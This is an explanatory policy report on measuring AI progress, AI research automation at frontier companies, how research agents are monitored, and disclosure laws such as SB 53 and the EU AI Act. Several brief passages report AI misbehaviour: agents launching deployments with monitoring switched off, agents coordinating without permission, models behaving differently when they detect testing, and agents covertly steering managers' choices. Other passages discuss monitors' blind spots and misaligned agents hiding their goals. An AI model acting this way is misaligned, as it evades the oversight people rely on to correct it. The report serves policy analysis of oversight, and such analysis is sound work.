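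The index treats each score as the result of three unknowns: the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number a for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, the index draws on over three dozen benchmarks, and a model needs at least four scores to be included. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) changed the statistical method to estimate uncertainty better.

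Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, the order reversed, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, so its score had moved by two points, as much as the gap between the two models. The index can show a legislator that the leading companies are close together, but probably not which of them is ahead.

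It is more useful for judging pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's data showed a smaller acceleration, also in 2024. Both sets of tests are weighted towards mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

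It is also unclear what "twice as fast" means here. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a true interval scale, on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree represents the same rise in temperature. METR's measure has this problem too. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The charts are fairly good evidence that progress is fast, but they can't show whether AI itself is improving exponentially.

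### Training compute and spending

Compute estimates measure what goes into a model. The usual approximation for a language model is:

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training data

A token is a word or part of a word, and the 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. In 2024 Meta disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The other method multiplies chips by time and speed. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours, and each chip ran at around 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. This gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, which is close enough to the first result to be useful.

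The developers of many of the most capable models publish neither set of numbers, so outsiders must guess from chip purchases, electricity use or financial accounts. The total is also a weaker guide to ability than it used to be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers now get much of their improvement from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it use more compute when it answers. The final training run is also a small part of what a company spends on research, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

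Spending can give earlier notice than test scores, because a company signs contracts for data centres years before it uses them, while a benchmark score arrives after the model exists. But the best spending figures, such as those in Anthropic's prospectus, became public because the company wanted to sell shares, so policymakers can't count on getting them regularly. The figures also show how much a company is building, but not what it will build.

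### Tests, hidden models and real work

Some benchmarks are bad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that evaluations are falling behind the progress they should measure and that doubts about their reliability are growing. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it approved one, judged three flawed and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

Better questions would not fix everything, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release. It also makes errors harder to correct for, because a model will look more capable than it is if it finds a loophole, but safer than it is if it behaves more cautiously under test.

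Outsiders also mostly test released models. In November METR, which had access to internal evidence, published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of the trend in capabilities was higher than Anthropic's published figure mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't judge the size of the gap.

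High scores look least impressive when models are tested on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch index, but neither met the organisation's standard for an employee. OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) explains that success varied widely around that average. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code for serving models.

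METR's results on its new tasks support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models did make some progress, though. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work on this task "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

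Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares AI performance on benchmarks with performance on real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates that the task horizon for real internal work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. The gap may arise partly because employees sometimes give agents tasks that are impossible or lack necessary information, but such tasks would have to be very common to explain a 33-fold difference.

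The gap matters more for policy if it is growing. If the horizon on real work doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's does, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Real work would then reach any given level a year and a half after the benchmark did, which is a short time for a legislature. More importantly, Naam claims that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly, and that the gap roughly tripled between June and October. This claim rests on only four months of data, from companies that have just started publishing it. If the trend holds up, forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong about timing.

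For now, people can look at different evidence and reach almost opposite conclusions. Naam finds that *AI 2027* overstated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks AI can do. Two weeks earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's Anthropic assessment as evidence that AI was several months ahead of the same scenario. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz was writing about the speed of research at one company and Naam was writing about the tasks that agents finish unaided at two others.

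### The parts of direction that go unmeasured

All these measures are about AI's abilities and pace of progress. They are slanted even on abilities, because METR and Epoch AI mostly test what a model can do alone. A model that made nurses much better at their jobs but could not do any of the work without them would score poorly.

Some figures on AI use exist, but they are coarse. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures don't distinguish a pupil who gets help with algebra from an employer who uses the same model to rank job applicants.

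Control is even harder to measure. One partial indicator is how far models with published weights lag behind models whose weights are kept private. Mantell and Stewart put this lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity. So if a company develops a dangerous hacking ability and keeps the weights private, the world may have about half a year before a model with similar abilities is public and nobody can withdraw it. Nobody seems to publish comparable data on who inside a company can stop a system, or how quickly.

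The most serious gap in what policymakers can see may be whether safety arrives before or after capability. Tracking this would mean regularly publishing what agents can do alongside what developers can reliably monitor, and comparing the two. There is no standard chart of what developers can monitor, so a policymaker can see that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every few months but has no way of telling whether oversight is keeping up. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, notes in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that risk management frameworks are still immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks".

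### Who explains the evidence to legislators

A legislator with a day to prepare for a vote won't reconcile Naam with Mowshowitz. Someone has to turn the measurements into advice, and governments have set up several kinds of body to do it.

| Body | Mandate | Access to private information | Speed | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), 1972–1995 | Warn Congress early of technology's likely effects | Could ask federal agencies for information; its board could issue subpoenas | Often one to two years for a full study | Board split evenly between the parties, but Congress set the budget |
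| *International AI Safety Report* | Summarise the science on what general-purpose AI can do and its risks | Works from existing research | Yearly, with some shorter updates | Writers control the content; the UK government provides part of the secretariat |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for all member states | No power to demand it | Yearly, with optional briefs | 40 experts serve in a personal capacity; the General Assembly appoints them |
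| National institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Test models and advise their own governments | Early access to some models, mostly through voluntary agreements | Can test a model within weeks | Part of the government |

The OTA was closest to the people who made decisions. Congressional committees asked it for studies, and its staff set out options without recommending one. In 1984 it published a paper on missile defence by the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified studies. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to guide policy. This is a good precedent for AI, because an analyst read secret evidence and gave legislators a public conclusion they could use. The paper also annoyed supporters of the programme. The OTA's board was balanced between the parties, but Congress still stopped funding the office in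 1995, after the majority changed.

World leaders asked for what became the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, which helps countries such as China and the United Kingdom take part in the same exercise but leaves each government to work out what to do. The writers can only summarise existing research, so the report has the same blind spots as existing measures of AI. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart is a key reference for the writers.

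The UN panel has a broader scope and a stronger claim to speak for countries that have no frontier AI developer. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 but excluded military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. This weakens the panel, which depends on cooperation, because most of the companies it needs to understand are American.

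National institutes come closest to solving the problem of access, but they share most of what they see only with their own governments. They also follow their governments' priorities. In 2025, the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

None of the four combines early access with a duty to inform a legislature, and the more international ones are also slow. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. A study that took as long as the OTA's did would describe AI systems that its readers no longer used. The *International AI Safety Report* published two shorter updates in late 2025 for roughly this reason, but a legislature would probably need something closer to a quarterly briefing from people who can see unreleased models.

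### Forecasts and early-warning indicators

A modest change in the doubling time can turn two weeks of work into 39, so policymakers may reasonably doubt whether forecasts should influence policy at all. A government that believed the fast forecast might pass heavy rules for systems that never arrive, and those rules would be hard to remove. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they don't try to resolve the dilemma with a single forecast.

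One way around this is to tie policy to what people observe. A legislature could decide now that a specified duty begins if agents pass some threshold. For instance, it might require a developer to admit outside evaluators before training its next model once the developer's agents can complete half of a set of week-long research tasks unaided. If progress stalls before then, the duty never starts and imposes very little burden. Collingridge would probably have liked this approach, because it doesn't require anyone to predict correctly when agents will pass the threshold.

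A trigger based on METR's time horizons still requires a forecast, but a much shorter one. If a government needs a year to hire inspectors and write guidance, and the horizon grows tenfold in that year, it should set the trigger at about a tenth of the level that worries it. If the doubling time is really seven months, the horizon grows only about 3.3-fold and the trigger goes off earlier than necessary, which is a much smaller mistake than a wrong ten-year forecast. Measurement errors are tolerable too. Even if METR's horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the trigger date moves by a little over four months at the current rate.

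Getting a reading that everyone accepts is harder. A 40-hour trigger would have been useless for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its possible horizons were 11, 71 and over 270 hours. Developers would also have a reason to dispute a result near the threshold or delay a test. A sensible rule would therefore use several indicators, including success on real tasks inside companies. It would also define in advance how to treat cheating and what happens when a test can no longer measure the best models.

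Someone also has to be required to make the measurements. METR chooses which models to evaluate, has limited capacity and tells readers not to treat its list as complete. In the summer of 2026, the list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so a law that relied on it would have had no measurement to use for them.

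## AI systems that help choose AI research

Frontier developers now use AI systems for much of the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. Researchers call this AI R&D automation. Its end point would be recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic thinks no one has reached that point yet and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

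Automation affects steering because outsiders who want to know where AI is heading depend on someone inside a company knowing. Suppose a team asks its agents for a cheaper way to train a model. Over a weekend the agents run 500 experiments, and the best results come from letting the model reason in a form people can't read. The team adopts the method because it saves money. Nobody at the company decided to make its models harder to monitor, and an honest employee might not mention the change if a regulator asked about the company's plans.

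### Doing, reviewing and deciding

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides AI R&D into three functions that companies can pass to agents.

- Doing the work includes writing research code, preparing training data and scoring a model's answers during training.
- Reviewing means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results.
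- Deciding has two parts. Direction-setting is the choice of research questions and experiments. Authorisation is the approval of steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run, a deployment or weaker oversight of agents.

Companies have a strong incentive to hand over all three, because the slowest stage limits the whole process. If people do half the work on a project and agents do the rest almost instantly, the project can go at most twice as fast as before. If people do a tenth, it can go at most ten times as fast. The fewer steps people keep, the more speed a company gains by handing over the next one. Anthropic has found that about 80% of the time in its Claude sessions is spent waiting for a person.

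Agents now do most of the hands-on work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By then, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from 3.1 in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves. These agents are expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of computing a day at list prices in August, and Udinmwen reported in November that some were using up to $23,000.

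The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to progress. A 2025 blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the guess may be too low now, but the objection to the measure still holds.

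### Levels of automation

A better measure would show how much of a task people still control. Epoch AI listed over sixty AI R&D tasks and rated the automation of each from 0 to 5, much as engineers rate self-driving cars.

| Automation level | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | People do the task without AI. |
| 1 and 2 | AI assists, but does less than at level 3. |
| 3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction. People make the decisions and put the parts together. |
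| 4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a general request. People supervise, correct and approve. |
| 5 | AI does the whole task without people. |

Agents can influence the direction of research well before level 5. At level 3, a researcher might tell an agent to test three particular settings. At level 4, the researcher might ask the agent to make a model better at long tasks, and the agent would choose what to test. The researcher still sets the goal, but the agent makes many of the smaller decisions about how to reach it.

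### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure automation

Anthropic uses this scale in an index of its own work. According to IT之家, the company collected about 15,000 R&D tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. By this method, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish the figures regularly.

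Claude is rating its own contribution and may overrate it. That would inflate the 26%, although a constant bias would not easily explain such a steep rise. The ratings may also understate what people do, because people settle many things in conversation, which leaves fewer records than an agent's log. Outside evaluators could check for these biases by rating a sample of the tasks themselves and interviewing the staff involved.

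Even a perfectly accurate 26% would not show how the tasks AI leads are spread across lines of research. Suppose a company has ten lines of research, each made up of ten equal tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, with people still doing most of the work in each. Or it might lead every task in two lines and six tasks across the other eight. The company would report 26% in both cases, but in the second it would already have two lines in which people did little except supervise. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

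The AI-led share of a company's work also depends on what the company counts as work. A reader commented on the Redwood Research blog that AI changes which work a company does. If agents make small experiments take almost no effort, a company will run thousands more of them, and the AI-led share will rise even if people still do all the most important work.

OpenAI instead measures how often agents succeed at what researchers ask them to do. For its September report, it had an AI agent look for evidence of how each task turned out and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results from the company's next report, in November. Agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, double the rate in March. On four-to-eight-hour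 tasks, their success rate without help rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates probably overstate how often the agents succeed if the November report also left out uncertain outcomes, since tasks with clear results are usually easier to get right. The trend is harder to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. The success rate can rise because agents improve or because people learn which tasks not to delegate. It can also stay flat while agents improve, if people give them harder work.

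The two companies' numbers can't be compared. A company whose staff delegated only a few easy tasks would have a high success rate by OpenAI's method and a low AI-led share by Anthropic's. Both companies agree, though, that AI's part in research is growing fast. METR, which had access to private evidence at Anthropic, considers it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

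### How much of the agents' activity people review

Anthropic doesn't publish how many transcripts its agents produce, but Pistillo and colleagues worked out a rough total from other figures. The company's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, which is one or two in every thousand. So:

- if they flag two in a thousand, the total is 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week;
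- if they flag one in a thousand, it is 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million.

People review about 50 of these. That is between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalates a larger share of its coding agents' activity for review, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

The Anthropic estimate covers only dedicated safety review on the company's most-used internal platform. It leaves out researchers who read their own agents' work as they go. Automated filters ranked the 50 transcripts as the most urgent, which makes them far more useful than 50 picked at random, and 50 might be enough if the filters are good.

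Nobody outside the companies can tell how good the filters are. An AI monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it monitors. OpenAI's agents have also launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Anthropic has a second system that checks actions before agents carry them out. In August, the system blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion actions, or about 0.002%, but this doesn't show how many harmful actions it missed.

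Pistillo and colleagues propose testing automated monitors and human reviewers together by planting faults, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and counting how many get past both. US airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has run such tests on automated monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Such a test would probably slightly overstate the reviewers' usual performance, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

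Speed matters as well as accuracy. In one incident OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If a large incident set off 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the review would take 100 weeks. Companies would presumably add reviewers in an emergency, but those reviewers would need to understand the work.

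### Who chooses the questions

People still make most of the important research decisions. OpenAI reports that its staff set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction. But in one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful thing people did was set the overall direction. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would be able to set its own research questions.

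Staff could gradually lose track of where research is heading without anyone deciding that they should. Researchers learn where a field is going partly by choosing experiments, seeing them fail and talking to each other about the failures. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen as researchers take these problems to agents, and one team has stopped holding them. This surely saves time, but it also removes one of the ways researchers found out what their colleagues were working on.

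Agents might also choose badly. Pistillo and colleagues are most concerned about misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such an agent could favour designs that make later models harder to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste compute. Its successors might inherit the same goals and be better at hiding them. But agents could also narrow the range of research without being misaligned. If a company rewards them for raising benchmark scores, they will choose questions whose answers raise those scores, and they will do this much faster than people could.

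Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person thinks independently. A manager might receive forty proposals a day, each with a clear summary and a recommendation by the agent that wrote it. To reject one, the manager has to find a flaw the agent didn't mention, while the agents wait. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour, though that figure doesn't show how often they would have chosen the same option unaided. A company could test whether its managers catch flaws by adding flawed proposals to the queue and counting how many they reject.

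OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is decent evidence that people there could still intervene. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. The following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so total use hardly changed.

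### When better AI speeds up AI research

Handing research to agents could also make AI progress much faster, leaving less time to notice where it is going. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether years of progress could happen in months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

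They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build. Better AI systems act as a larger and more skilled research workforce, which builds still better systems, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAI may have enough compute to run AI systems equivalent to about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Chan and colleagues estimate that the company could generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and in one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the 20 million figure. This assumes that AI systems with expert research skills would cost about as much to run as current ones.

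More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times software quality doubles each time the research workforce doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a proportionally larger workforce, so each gain feeds the next:

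- If r is 1.2, doubling the workforce makes the software about 2.3 times as good. The workforce then grows 2.3-fold, which improves the software about 2.7-fold in the next round, so progress accelerates.
- If r is 1, every round brings another doubling, and progress continues at the same rate.
- If r is 0.8, the first round brings a 1.7-fold improvement and the second a 1.6-fold one, and progress gradually fades.

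The paper's model expresses this as:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is software quality and c is a constant. λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves, and r is λ ÷ β. When r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software improves.

Chan and colleagues use estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take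 about five weeks.

The result is striking, but the data behind it are weak. The 90% intervals for the three estimates run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would fade. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on having more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates would be too low in another respect, because they ignore improvements developers make after a model's initial training.

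The 17 months also assume that AI has already automated all the research and that nothing else gets in the way. Several things might:

- **Compute.** If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. If small experiments remain informative, it might. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled.
- **Data.** The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can also learn from their own attempts at checkable tasks such as programming, but in biology they may have to wait for slower and noisier experiments.
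- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** If people still did a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, however good the agents were. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.
- **Time.** Large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without starting again.

Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains so far are too small to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The estimates of r can't support a confident forecast either way, but they make an explosion hard to rule out. Much of the evidence that would narrow the estimates is in companies' own records.

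### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report three kinds of information. To judge whether an explosion is likely, officials would need to know what slows research down and how companies divide spending between staff, experiments and running agents. To detect the start of one, they would need regular figures on how much research AI does and how quickly algorithms are improving. To judge whether people are still in control, they would need to know how companies decide to use agents more widely, where agents take part in high-stakes decisions, and what has gone wrong. Other researchers have suggested tracking how staff divide their time.

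Pistillo and colleagues add measures of reviewing and deciding. Companies report rather little of this at present:

| Indicator | What companies report in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Automation level for each type of task | Anthropic publishes overall shares. OpenAI publishes success rates by type of task, but no levels. |
| Lines of research in which AI leads every task | There seem to be no public figures. |
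| Spending on staff, experiments and agents | Both companies publish parts of this, such as Anthropic's compute shares. |
| How researchers divide their time | OpenAI covered this in its November report. |
| Planted faults that get past monitors and people | There are tests of monitors, but no published tests of human reviewers. |
| Time from an agent's action to a fix | OpenAI has given times for individual incidents. Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week. |
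| Compute that agents can use without approval | There seem to be no public figures. |
| Decisions reserved for people | Anthropic is considering such a rule but hasn't specified which decisions it would cover. |
| Flawed proposals that managers reject | There seem to be no public figures. |

The companies report most about the work agents have already taken over and least about the decisions agents might take over next. The reports are voluntary, and each company chooses its own measures. Existing disclosure laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to measure. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels. OpenAI also says that it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

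A list of decisions reserved for people would be the easiest item to add, since it would reveal no technical secrets. Without one, nobody can tell whether an agent has exceeded its authority. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy, but this describes its current practice. Publishing a list would commit the company to continuing that practice, or at least to announcing a change.

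Discretionary compute, the amount agents can use for experiments without asking permission, would be harder to measure but would show how far they could pursue their own ideas. An agent that can choose research questions but has no compute can only make suggestions. The nearest public figure is Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research used about 12% of its R&D compute, but it doesn't show how much of that use a person had approved.

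Companies would have to count the computing used by groups of agents as well as by single ones, since OpenAI's agents have already coordinated without permission. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time. If each could use 1,000 chip-hours without approval, together they could use 30 million, close to the roughly 31 million that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

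## What developers must disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves what to publish about their research agents. Governments have begun to require other kinds of disclosure. The rules that matter most to frontier developers are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Legislators wrote these rules mainly to prevent disasters involving particular models, so outsiders learn much less from them about where development is heading.

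### Who reports what, and to whom

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

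The AI Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Companies have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used about 4 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

| Law | Start | Main disclosures | Deadline for serious incidents | Largest penalty |
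| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Public: a safety framework and a report on each released model. Confidential: summaries of risk from internal use, for the Office of Emergency Services. | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus registration and a list of major owners. Filings go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
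| Illinois, SB 315 | Registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report. Filings go to the state's emergency management agency. | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Public: a summary of training content. For authorities and companies that build on the model: technical documents. For systemic-risk models: a safety framework and a detailed Model Report, for the EU's AI Office. | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

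All three state laws also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The core of the American laws is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from its own internal use. The developer writes the framework itself, and breaking it is a violation. This turns a disclosure into a commitment, but it also rewards vagueness, because a developer can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. The California State Assembly noted in an analysis that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what the disclosures contain. New York's wording is slightly stricter, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them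 to describe how they "approach" it.

When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts: the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were.

"Catastrophic risk" here covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A developer whose agents replaced a million office workers would not have to mention it in any of these assessments.

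Several of these rules changed in 2026. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law than the earlier text was, though still markedly different in some ways. Illinois followed on July 6. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only the Illinois law requires independent audits, which the next section covers.

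The EU's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that it did not change the August date for models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to comply.

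The European penalties are far larger than the American ones. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, so an American fine of $1 million would equal about eleven minutes of its revenue. At that rate, a European fine of three per cent of annual revenue would be about $1.4 billion. The AI Office can also demand documents and commission independent evaluations with access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The office has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how readily it will use them.

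### Which parts of direction the rules reveal

| Part | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilities | Dangerous abilities of released models, in summary | The same | More detail, mostly for the AI Office |
| Order | Which safeguards a developer promises to have before it goes further | The same | The same, for systemic-risk models |
| Pace | Release dates | Release dates | Training compute and notice of large models, for officials |
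| Uses | Intended uses and restrictions | The same | Intended uses, and some internal uses of released models |
| Control | Internal governance and security of weights | The same, plus major owners | Internal governance and security of weights |

The frameworks help outsiders see the order in which a developer plans to introduce abilities and safeguards. For example, if a framework rules out wide internal use of a model until staff have tested the system that monitors it, outsiders know that oversight is supposed to come before autonomy at that company. If the company later drops the rule, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. But the frameworks cover only this order, and need not include which abilities the company wants next.

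Article 52 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice of how fast AI development is moving. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations, which could be before training ends. This is valuable in principle, but every new frontier model passes the threshold easily, so the Commission learns that another large model is coming and little about what it is for.

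New York and Illinois require privately held developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, or did in the past five years. Publicly traded developers must list only owners of 50% or more, though securities law separately covers large shareholders of listed companies. Neither state requires developers to disclose who inside the company can stop a training run.

None of the four laws requires developers to publish their research plans or how they divide their compute. Outsiders still depend on documents such as Anthropic's prospectus for information about compute.

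### The internal deployment gap

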